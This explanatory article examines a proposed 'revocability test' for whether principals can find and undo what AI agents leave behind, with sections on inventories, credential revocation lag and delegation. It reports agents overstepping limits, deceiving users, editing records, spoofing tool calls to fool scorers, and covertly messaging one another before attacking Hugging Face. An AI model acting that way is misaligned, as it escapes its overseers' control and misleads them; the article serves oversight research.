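# Revocability as a test for what AI agents leave behind

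## What the revocability test asks

The revocability test is a proposed criterion for judging what an AI agent leaves behind when it finishes a piece of work, such as a program that runs every night, a password that still opens a database, an altered record, or a message in somebody's inbox. Under the test, a leftover is acceptable, and counts as supervised, only if the person or organisation the agent works for can both find it and undo it. Most of the difficulty comes from the words "find" and "undo", each of which covers several abilities.

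### Agents, principals and artifacts

An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as replying in text. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent can deal directly with a flight-booking website. Agents can also work from a loosely worded task, which conventional software cannot do, and this explains much of the trouble with what they leave behind. Somebody who asks an agent to sort out next month's travel has not said which accounts, files and messages the job will involve, and so has no advance list of what will exist afterwards.

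An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and who may correct it. The term comes from economics and the common law of agency, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies theory from both to AI. An AI agent can have several principals at once. For its Claude models, Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. Whether "the principal" can find a leftover may therefore depend on which principal is looking. For example, the operator of a hotel's booking assistant can read a server log that the guest never sees.

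An artifact is anything an agent creates or changes that outlasts the step that produced it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, covers files, tickets, spreadsheets, calendars, emails and databases. It warns that later agents or people may treat such things as settled evidence long after the run that produced them, and notes that they can also trigger other automated processes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, are concerned with shutting agents down, so their list includes subtasks on remote machines, entries in a work queue, scheduled jobs, credentials passed to others, reservations, and webhooks (standing arrangements by which one service notifies another when something happens). The definition covers both the survey's items, most of which only hold information, and Zhu and Wang's, most of which can act.

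An artifact persists if it continues to exist or act after the agent's task has ended. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six things that may persist, namely an agent's conversation, its unfinished task, its memories, its learned procedures, the state of its surroundings, and its authority to act. One can persist without another. For example, a company can delete an agent's conversation and leave its database password working. The paper recommends reporting persistence separately for each object, and the revocability test likewise judges each artifact rather than the agent as a whole.

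### Why "it is still running" settles nothing

Persistence is not itself the fault. A principal who switched off everything still running after an agent finished would stop some things that should be left running and miss some that are at fault.

An agent's task often requires it to leave something running. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta that lets customers run Claude agents on a schedule, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) ("cron" is the standard scheduler on Unix computers). A customer who asks such an agent for a weekly sales summary wants the scheduled job to still exist next week. Stopping things also has drawbacks. Lu (2026) notes in *Safe AI Evaluation* that where a service must keep operating, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

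*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of permission that let users choose what an agent may do after it completes a task. At the strictest level, the agent may not stay, and its access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points are all removed. At the middle level, it may remain available but may not start anything unasked. At the loosest, it may act on its own initiative within the original task, but it may not enter new applications or devices or acquire new access, so it may not open new accounts. These permissions determine whether a scheduled job should exist, while the revocability test checks whether the user could find that job six months later and remove it.

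Zhu and Wang point out that even when every process is idle, a credential, a timed trigger or a half-completed operation at an outside provider, left behind by an agent, can still produce an effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extreme risks, notes that a long-running process may stay tightly constrained, while one brief action may have lasting consequences. An agent can delete the only copy of an archive in about a second, for example. The evaluation organisation METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a narrower worry, agents that keep running outside human control, but most of what agents leave behind comes nowhere near that.

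### The two clauses

An artifact is supervised if and only if

1. the principal can find it, and
2. the principal can undo it.

An artifact that fails either clause is unsupervised. (The word has no connection with supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples.)

An artifact can easily fail one clause of the test while passing the other. Suppose an agent starts a helper program on a rented server, and the only record of the program disappears when the session closes. A single command would end the program, but nobody knows it is there. Now suppose an agent emails a scan of a traveller's passport to the wrong airline. Anyone checking the sent folder could find the message in a minute, but no command will bring the scan back. Both artifacts are unsupervised. Better records would make the helper program findable but wouldn't help with the passport, so it is useful to consider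 the clauses separately when something fails.

The word "can" matters in both clauses because the test concerns what the principal is able to do. A principal who never opens the inventory (the list of artifacts the principal works from) may still have only supervised artifacts. This is a weaker sense of supervision than the everyday one, in which somebody is watching, but it suits the reason people use agents. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that an agent is valuable because nobody has to inspect each step, and that the work of checking then moves into a surrounding system of permissions, logs, points at which a person can interrupt, and means of repair.

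Shi and DiFranzo's evidence suggests that this machinery is lopsided, at least in public. They read 63 public sources on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which functions each one clearly described. Access to tools was clear in 40 sources and monitoring records in 37. Recovery, which they define as whatever "stops, reverses, compensates for, or repairs" an action, was clear in 2. They chose sources rich in technical detail and measured what developers and researchers describe, so we cannot infer from the count how many systems lack a means of recovery. But a principal reading the public literature would learn far more about the first clause than the second.

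A supervised artifact may still be a bad one. A nightly job that sends the wrong figures to the whole sales team passes the test as long as the company can see the job and cancel it. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction about "rollbacks", their name for infrastructure that helps to void or undo an agent's actions. They treat rollbacks as only providing the option to undo a decision, and leave when somebody should do so as a separate question.

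### Revoking, reversing and compensating

"Undo" can mean revoke, reverse or compensate. Revoking an artifact ends its power to act from now on but leaves its past effects in place. Reversing an action restores the state that existed before it. Compensating means taking a new action to make up for an earlier one that can't be reversed.

One of the prototypes that Kochar and colleagues built has an agent book a weekend trip. The agent looks up flights, reserves a hotel room, buys a non-refundable plane ticket, and gives the airline the traveller's passport details. The traveller can revoke the agent's access to the booking account, which prevents further purchases but does not undo the ticket purchase. Releasing the hotel room reverses the reservation, since the hotel's calendar shows the room as free again. If the ticket is for the wrong day, the company that runs the agent can only compensate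 the traveller, for instance by paying for another ticket. The company then bears the cost of the first ticket, and that loss is residue, meaning whatever remains after an undo.

Engineers already build the first two operations separately. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that extend themselves, with one command that retires an agent and another that rewinds it. Retiring an agent removes its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. The command also retires any agents that agent started, beginning with the most deeply nested. Rewinding takes an agent back to an earlier turn and uses a journal to restore the files it changed. Neither command can undo a web request that has already left the machine.

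Revocation comes in degrees. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates ending an agent's active session from removing its identity, because an agent whose session has ended may keep its registration and the trust other systems place in it. Similarly, under common law a principal ends an agency by revoking the agent's authority, but the legal status of the agent's earlier acts is a separate question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual framework for AI agents, recommends that the document revoking authority also settle the status of those acts.

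Requiring only that the principal can "undo" an artifact is imprecise, because the sense of "undo" that matters depends on the artifact. If nobody has used a password yet, the principal only needs to revoke it. An altered record does not act, so there is nothing to revoke, and the principal needs to reverse the change. Some artifacts cannot be undone in any sense. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) counts disclosures to outsiders among the effects that compensating actions cannot undo, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says that anyone cleaning up after an agent should separate what they can correct or revoke from what they can only report. Anything the principal can only report fails the second clause.

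### Abortable plans

The earliest close statement of the idea is in *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a wiki entry by an early theorist of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In its example, an AI is told to paint a car pink and starts by building nanomachines, microscopic self-copying robots that will do the painting. Its operators press a working shutdown button, and the AI switches off or suspends itself, but the nanomachines it has already made may carry on.

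An abort button requires the AI to prepare before anyone presses it. The AI has to build the nanomachines so that an abort instruction at any moment will make all of them, including copies, destroy themselves with minimal further action by the AI. Yudkowsky's standard is that the part of the plan already carried out and the abort should together have minimum impact on the world.

A shared self-destruct instruction satisfies both clauses of the revocability test. Nobody has to hunt for individual machines, because they all respond to the same instruction. Self-destruction also goes further than revocation, since millions of machines would remain if they merely stopped. Paint already on the car would be residue, which the entry does not discuss. The assumption that the AI designs its own artifacts is harder to apply to present-day agents. An office agent sends email through a mail system that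 somebody else built, and it cannot put a self-destruct into a message on another company's server.

Present-day agents have more mundane equivalents of the nanomachines. Lu observes that stopping an agent may not stop work that it has delegated to another agent, scheduled for later, or launched as an independent program. Stopping it can even trigger a new task, if another program is set to start one when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown that relies on protected records of everything each agent started, whereas Yudkowsky's abort does not depend on such records. Lu also accepts that shutdown may be unable to undo an external effect, such as a change to another organisation's system.

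### A proposal, and its nearest relatives

The revocability test has been proposed, but no known law, technical standard or company policy uses its two clauses to decide which leftovers are acceptable. Competing criteria include the simpler question of whether the principal authorised the leftover.

The closest adopted rule to the revocability test comes from one developer, OpenAI. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, tells a model to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to favour approaches that are easy to reverse. One of its examples is an agent that archives old promotional emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can get them back. Before an irreversible step, it suggests precautions such as backing up the existing state, keeping a clear record of actions, and outlining how to reverse them. Every grant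 of autonomy must also include a timer after which the model stops, and sub-agents must respect requests to stop work.

A record of actions helps the principal find what an agent left behind, and a reversal procedure helps undo it, so a model that followed all of this would leave mostly supervised artifacts. But the *Model Spec* treats reversibility as a preference to weigh against cost, speed and quality, whereas the revocability test requires it. The *Model Spec* also ranks approaches that the model itself can easily reverse above those that need further action from the user. Under the test, the principal must be able to reverse the agent's actions, which matters most when the agent has crashed or the principal no longer trusts it. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

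Governments have used reversibility more loosely. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that deploy agents, as announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by MDDI, the country's digital ministry. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the framework lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as one risk factor, alongside tolerance for error, access to sensitive data and the complexity of the task. Organisations weigh these factors before deployment, and the framework sets no pass mark for what an agent leaves behind. *AI Debris* (2026) addresses the period after a system fails, proposing a protocol for decommissioning it. The paper covers artifacts as well as the influence that a retired system continues to have on people's decisions and trust.

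### The invoice case

An invented case gives the two clauses something ordinary to work on. A company tells its agent to correct overdue invoices overnight. The company is the principal. By morning the agent has finished and its session has closed, and it has left behind:

- a scheduled job,
- an access key,
- 200 changed customer records,
- 30 emails to customers,
- a data feed that a partner company reads.

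## Finding everything an agent left behind

The company in the invoice case can't undo anything it doesn't know about, so it has to build the five-item list itself. The list covers 233 artifacts if each record and email is counted separately. The company can build the list by asking the agent, reading a log of the agent's actions, or comparing its systems before and after the work.

### Asking the agent

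Asking the agent what it left behind takes little effort, and its answer may include things that no record shows, such as why it made a second copy of a spreadsheet. But an agent can only list changes it detected. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as running a code checker or clearing out old build files, had a destructive side effect that was not apparent from the command itself. Some commands deleted source files, and others overwrote settings. No agent working with an ordinary file system reliably prevented the damage, though the experiment did not test whether agents could report it afterward.

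Asking a second agent to check may not help much. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident at a university lab that used six agents for its daily work. One of them installed a developer tool after an oversight agent had told it not to. About 18 hours later, the oversight agent, which ran on another company's model, found an unauthorised package during a routine review and removed it. Only a forensic review, about three days after the incident, found the rest: 107 unauthorised directories, and a registry of the lab's skills (packaged abilities that agents can use) that no longer listed any of the original 17.

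The 17 missing entries matter for any inventory of what an agent left behind, because a list of new files would not include them. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed the events from system logs, command history and messages between the agents. They also questioned the agent responsible, but treated its answers as self-report, not as evidence of what had happened inside it.

### Reading a log

A log doesn't depend on the agent's memory or honesty, as long as the agent can't write to it. If it can, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own account.

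Even a perfect log records only the agent's actions, and the company needs a list of their results. An accurate entry may show that the agent ran a clean-up script without listing the files the script deleted. In the hardest tasks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compiled programs or chains of scripts hide the effect, so the text of the command reveals little about it. Somebody also has to work out which results still exist. If the invoice agent creates a temporary key and deletes it five minutes later, the log will contain both events, but the inventory should not include the key.

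### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison shows only what changed, regardless of what the agent did or reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* builds one into the file system. After each command, the agent sees a summary of every file created, changed or deleted, and it can restore an earlier snapshot before the user accepts the changes. In some runs, an agent saw that the changes did not fit its task and restored the snapshot on its own, though it had not been prompted to look for damage.

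A comparison covers only what was in the first snapshot. Comparing snapshots of the company's customer database would reveal the 200 changed records, but not the emails in customers' inboxes or the partner's copy of the feed. It also would not show who made each change. If a clerk corrected six other records that night, the comparison would list 206, and the company would need the log to separate them. A disclosure may leave no difference to find, because an agent can copy a customer list to an outside address without changing the list.

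### What can outlive a session

An agent's session can leave behind more than the files somebody saved on purpose, even if the principal who closed it assumes everything else is gone. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes three ways this can happen.

An agent can leave behind a tool registration, which ties a name to a piece of code. Until something removes the registration, any agent that uses the name runs that code. An agent can also leave an event subscription, which, until something cancels it, starts some code whenever a particular event occurs. Finally, an agent can leave saved state. A program may write its working data to disk at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next, along with anything an earlier agent put there.

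In Wang's running example, one agent registers a tool for tidying data and sets it to write dates with the year first. A second agent later calls a tool of the same name, expecting the month first, and its analysis comes out wrong. An ordinary log shows only a successful tool call. An agent working on invoices could cause the same kind of error for the next agent that handles due dates.

Wang compared two kinds of logging on 4,000 runs with planted faults. Standard logging, which covers tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors, captured 25% of the relevant state. Enhanced logging, which adds changes to the registry, event triggers and the spread of state between agents, captured 75%. The experiment's design fixed both figures in advance, so they illustrate how much the choice of what to log matters but don't estimate how much real systems miss.

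Another of Wang's experiments suggests that monitoring an agent's results would not reveal such leftovers either. Over 2,000 runs in each condition, agents with the persistent state switched on succeeded on 74.4% to 74.6% of tasks, compared with 74.7% without it, although their behaviour drifted by about 5% on average. In the paper's most worrying scenario, a malicious plug-in for the agent framework AutoGPT survives restarts and intercepts commands. Wang assembled this scenario from documented features and did not run it on a real installation.

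Inspecting the registry directly would reveal a substituted tool that is missing from the log. This is the comparison method again, with the snapshot extended to places most people would not think to include.

### Visible and hidden residue

No snapshot that the principal could take would capture everything an agent leaves behind. Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes this point on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, by comparing an agent to a processor that guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in its internal memory, and the Spectre attack of 2018 showed that an attacker could read secrets from them. An agent likewise acts before it knows whether it has understood the user, and traces of its actions remain after somebody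 corrects it.

Sethumadhavan separates visible residue, such as bad outputs, stale files and stray processes, from hidden residue, such as the timing and volume of network requests, or summaries of the agent's working text that software has sent to outside servers. Asking a capable agent to clean up after itself might remove much of the visible residue, but he thinks it very unlikely to work for the hidden kind, because the agent has no interface through which to observe it. An agent's residue also has more time to spread than a processor's, because an agent may work on a misunderstanding for minutes, while a processor's wrong guess lasts nanoseconds.

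Users' complaints about a directory full of junk justify paying somebody to fix it, but nobody complains about a summary they cannot see. Each company involved can also argue that hidden residue is another's job. The model provider can point to the business that deployed the agent, the business to the makers of the software that runs the agent, and those makers to the operating system. The user bears the combined risk and is usually the least able to inspect anything. Sethumadhavan expects hidden residue to remain an afterthought, as it largely did in processors, where the class of leaks that includes Spectre still has no complete fix after about eight years.

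This is an argument from analogy, with no measurement of how much hidden residue agents produce. A summary on a provider's server is hidden from the invoice company but not from the provider, so a contract could make it findable by requiring the provider to list what it holds. By contrast, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that files, tickets and shared records remain at least partly inspectable even when they are widely distributed. What has happened to copies inside other organisations is a separate problem.

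### A handle on each outside effect

An inventory is easier to build if every artifact carries its own label. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored from earlier sessions. It holds that messages, payments, files and other outside effects must remain traceable to the internal record that authorised them. Besides its content, each record should include who or what authorised it, where it applies, a provenance chain (its source, its date and any changes made on the way) and a recoverability handle, the means of rolling back what followed from it.

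For example, suppose each of the 30 customer emails carries an identifier for an entry in the agent's records, and the entry contains the invoice the agent relied on and the instruction that permitted it to write the email. If one invoice turns out to be wrong, the company can look up every email and record change that came from it. It can also trace a puzzling email back to its invoice and instruction. Without these identifiers, the company would have to search by date and guess.

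Ding and colleagues find that typical agent logs store the surface text without the source, time or degree of trust that such tracing needs. The survey's scheme also leaves a weakness in handles, because something has to attach them. A handle that the mail system stamps on every message an agent sends is as reliable as an outside log, but one that the agent writes is a self-report. In either case, an effect that reaches the world by a route nobody planned will have no handle.

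The record a handle points to also has to be true. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested this by restoring a saved state from partway through a task, adding a receipt stating that a certain step had succeeded, and letting an agent continue. The receipt raised the agent's success rate by 10 points when the step's effect was present and lowered it by 17 when the effect was missing. In another test, agents did worse when the record was cleaned up but the error remained than when the record was left unedited. A company that corrects its inventory before checking the actual systems may therefore do harm, particularly if it hands the inventory to the next agent.

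### The arithmetic of a complete inventory

Finding every artifact is much harder than finding nearly all of them. Suppose that a company finds each artifact with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all *n* of them is then *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37, so the company would miss at least one artifact about 63% of the time. For the 233 artifacts in the invoice case, the chance of finding them all falls to about 0.10. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, the company would need *p* to be about 0.9995, or one miss in roughly 2,000.

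In practice, misses are seldom independent. The 200 changed records sit in one table, and whoever finds one will probably find the others. In the extreme case, where the company finds either everything or nothing, the chance of a complete inventory is 0.99 instead of 0.37. The average number missed is still one, but the misses all happen at once. In the incident that Cuadros and Maiga describe, the first review missed all 107 directories.

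Combining methods helps if they miss different artifacts. Three methods that each find 90% of artifacts, and whose misses are independent, would together miss one in 1,000, and the chance of finding all 100 would rise to about 0.90. In practice, they miss some of the same artifacts. The agent's report and the log may both omit a file that a script deleted, and none of the three methods would find a summary on a provider's server.

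The formula also gives every artifact equal weight. Missing one of the 30 emails would matter little, but missing the access key would leave someone with access to the customer database.

### METR's list of agent incidents

All of this assumes the agent isn't trying to spoil the inventory. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected before July 2026, in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post), and companies shared the last 2 anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

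An AI grader scored each incident for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope, and deception as the steps it took to avoid detection, including lying to users and concealing or erasing evidence. Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

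No agent in the incidents METR lists took effective steps to disable monitoring or to erase evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of these incidents. This supports relying on outside logs over agents' own reports, which were misleading in many of these cases. But the list is biased, because an agent that had erased its traces well would be less likely to appear on it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

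Agents can also try to disguise traces they leave elsewhere. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute discovered the incident through unusual network traffic, a record that did not depend on the agent's account.

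### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026 OpenAI needed a much larger inventory. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, and it meant each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 of them used Artifactory, the company's internal store of software packages, as an unsanctioned message board, where their messages stayed for other agents to read. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

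People at OpenAI saw agents using such a board at least twice before the July attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note on 12 May, asking others for a missing file, and an internal team observed message-board activity later that month. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

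On 4 July heavy agent traffic took Artifactory down. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the board as a side effect. The principal was a large organisation, and some of its staff had found the board, but the leaders of the response did not know about it or see why communication between agents mattered. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, this time by writing messages into directory names.

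On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials led to the full investigation. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had already found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

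METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how outsiders then reconstructed the board. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in all at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a copy of about 20 million entries from the part of Artifactory that held the board. Agents had started their messages with "zz" so that these would appear first in a listing, which let the investigators pick out about 1.2 million entries. Most were pieces of files that agents had split across hundreds or thousands of entries. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

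To learn who had written the messages, and why, the investigators needed the agents' transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check this set, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their authors in the set. It could trace only 3 of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to an agent there. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a plain text search for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

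METR repeated the check on the larger set. It traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them and 6 more to a specific agent, and could not trace the last one. It concluded that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of it, because some ended early or lost a section when an agent's computing environment reset.

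The gaps were of the kinds that smaller inventories have:

- After a reset, one agent saw messages that it had written and did not remember sending. Its own report would have left them out.
- A background process posted one message hours after an agent had started it. The transcript contained the command that launched the process but not the message.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which an agent had arranged for false output to appear in the record.

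The spoofing METR found consisted of small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but it still qualifies the reassuring result from METR's earlier list. Agents often edited the log files inside their own environments, but METR found none that had managed to alter past entries in OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a separate mechanism. Keeping the log elsewhere protected existing entries but could not guarantee that new ones were accurate, because agents had broken into the machinery that ran their commands and returned the results.

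Besides the main board, the agents left messages elsewhere in Artifactory, on an outside file service and in Hugging Face datasets. METR's search for alternative channels missed one of these, a set of property fields attached to stored files, which was found only through a separate search for deleted messages. The sample of 100 could not have revealed it, since every message in the sample came from the main board.

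METR believes the other channels carried a small minority of the communication. It is less sure of its detailed findings, because it had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. METR estimates the analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits.

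## Stopping artifacts that can still act

Some of what an agent leaves behind can keep acting after the agent has finished, including scheduled jobs, access keys, roles (sets of permissions attached to an account), and sub-agents (helper agents that an agent starts). To revoke such an artifact, the principal has to identify the grant (the permission the artifact relies on), withdraw it, withdraw everything delegated from it, and confirm that nothing is still using the grant.

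### What stopping the agent leaves running

As Lu notes, stopping an agent may not stop the work it has handed on. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its principal then receives a cancellation notice, revokes the agent's token (a string of characters the agent presents to show what it may do), and sees that the agent's process has exited. These are the usual signs that work has stopped, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a program on another machine can still pick it up and act on the reservation.

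Tools that are already running can also finish after a stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small scripted programs with no AI model. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run or let a deadline pass, and recorded whether the tool's effect still occurred. Every framework had at least one ordinary kind of tool whose effect occurred after the cancellation. In three frameworks the effect could also occur after a deadline passed, while OpenAI's did not allow a deadline on a tool that it could not interrupt. The tests show that the failure can happen but did not measure how often it does, and each one covered only a single action already under way.

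Some systems give operators only limited ways to stop agents. *Airlock* (2026) lists the controls available in various frameworks. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, the operator can cancel tasks only one at a time, and a cancellation may fail. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has limits on time and on the number of steps, but no stop command.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out what a true stop would require of a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. After the stop, no tool starts, no new request goes to the model, pending requests for approval lapse, and the agent's helpers stop too. The paper reports tests of these requirements but leaves open a further one, that the model should later receive only true information about the stop. A harness may violate it by telling the model that somebody denied a request when in fact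 the stop closed it.

### Identifying the grant

After stopping the agent, the principal still has to find the permissions behind each artifact. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes an alert for cases where an AI agent gives someone a sensitive role. The alert identifies the agent, the role and the account that received it. *Persistence* suggests searching the logs for permission changes and contacting the project's owner. The owner can then delete the agent's service account (an account used by software rather than a person), replace the project's keys, and delete any machines or accounts that the agent created without authorisation.

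In Google's example, the agent has given a user the role for administering stored passwords and keys. Deleting the agent would not take this role away, so the principal also has to remove the grant. Google warns that deleting the service account may disrupt other work, because everything else that signs in with it loses access.

Fear of such disruption may explain why many credentials stay live for years. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, retests those it finds. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian says teams leave them in place because replacing them could break working systems. The company sells tools for this problem, and its sample consists of leaked credentials, not ones that agents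 left behind. Even so, many of these credentials would pass the second clause of the revocability test, since their owners could delete them at any time.

### Why withdrawal lags

An artifact may keep working for a while after the principal withdraws a grant, mainly because many services never check whether a token has been revoked.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a standard for withdrawing the tokens that applications use to access each other's services, describes two token designs. In the first, the token is only a reference, and the service that receives it asks the issuer each time what it permits, so revocation takes effect at the next use. In the second, the token is self-contained, and the service can verify it without contacting the issuer, typically by checking a signature and an expiry time written into the token. This is faster, but the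 service can't tell from the token whether the issuer has revoked it.

Suppose an agent receives a self-contained 60-minute token at 9:00, and its principal revokes access at 9:01. The agent cannot renew the token, but it can keep using it until 10:00. If revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the agent keeps access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most.

Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, last one hour by default. Microsoft built a system that notifies services of certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account, so that they can reject a token before it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security company ERNW, found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the researchers could read supported this system, or about 4.5%. An application must also request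 the revocable kind of token, and some of Microsoft's own applications did not. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes an extension of the system to service principals, the identities that software, including agents, can run under.

A second cause of delay is that a deletion reaches some of a large provider's many servers later than others. Leon measured this for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, the researchers deleted a Google API key and sent three to five requests a second until the key stopped working. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google tells users on its deletion screen that a deleted key can no longer be used, and it closed Aikido's report without planning a fix.

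| Credential | How long it worked after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Google service account key | about 5 seconds |
| Newer Gemini API key | about 1 minute |
| Google API key | about 8 to 23 minutes (median 16) |
| Microsoft token with event notices, SharePoint and Teams | mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft token with event notices, Exchange | often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft token without event notices | until it expires, up to 90 minutes |

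The Microsoft timings with event notices are rough because they rest on only three measurements for each combination of service and event. The spread in Google's figures is more informative. Google already withdraws other credentials within seconds, which suggests that the long delay is a design choice.

Revocation delays that hardly matter for a person can matter a great deal for an agent. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the length of the delay by the rate of use. A 60-second delay allows 60 unauthorised requests at one request a second and 6,000 at 100 a second. At the higher rate, a 60-minute token would allow 360,000. A short delay can also defeat the revocation entirely. Leon cites a finding by Eduard Agavriloae that Amazon's AWS took about four seconds to stop accepting deleted keys, long enough to create new credentials with them. A principal who has withdrawn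 a key should therefore check again after the delay for anything created with the key in the meantime.

Another option is to leave the token alone and change what it permits. AWS's temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, but AWS checks their permissions at every request, according to its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore make a role's existing credentials useless by removing all of the role's permissions, although the change may take a few minutes to spread.

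### Expiry by default

A grant with an end date expires even if nobody remembers it. This matters most for artifacts that an inventory misses. If every key an agent creates lasts for one day, a key that nobody found will stop working within a day, even though the principal never passed the first clause of the test for it.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the lag but require more renewals. A one-hour token must be renewed 24 times a day, and a five-minute token 288 times. If the service that issues the tokens fails for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens stops. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and reports that they made its products less reliable "without eliminating risks". Once its event notices were in place, it allowed tokens to last up to 28 hours. A stolen token could then work for more than a day if none of the listed events occurred, though Insinuator found that only 7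 of the 33 supporting resources issued tokens that lasted that long.

An end date also does nothing if the artifact can renew itself. A scheduled job that fetches a new token whenever the old one expires can run for years, so renewal has to depend on something the principal controls. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one option, *heartbeat* credentials, which a helper loses unless its parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. Stopping the parent then stops the helper within a known time. The paper also adds protection against restored checkpoints that would revive authority an agent had already used.

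Parakhin proposes expiry by number of uses instead of by time. A credential good for 50 requests allows at most 50 after revocation, however fast the agent works. In simulation this limit held exactly, while a credential with a 60-second life allowed 6,000 requests. The limit applies to each credential separately, so a team of 155 agents with one credential each could still make 7,750 requests. A slow agent could also keep its 50 requests for months, which is a reason to set a time limit as well, though neither kind of limit helps much if a single request can delete a database.

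When work is meant to continue, somebody has to decide whether to renew it. A company could set its weekly sales summary job to expire every 90 days, and would then have to confirm about four times a year that it still wants the summary. This takes little effort for one job, but the effort adds up over hundreds, and people who receive many such requests may approve them without checking.

### Withdrawing what the agent delegated

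An agent may have passed its authority on to others. Suppose it starts five helpers, each of these starts five more, and each of those starts another five. That leaves 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants to stop. A fourth level would add 625.

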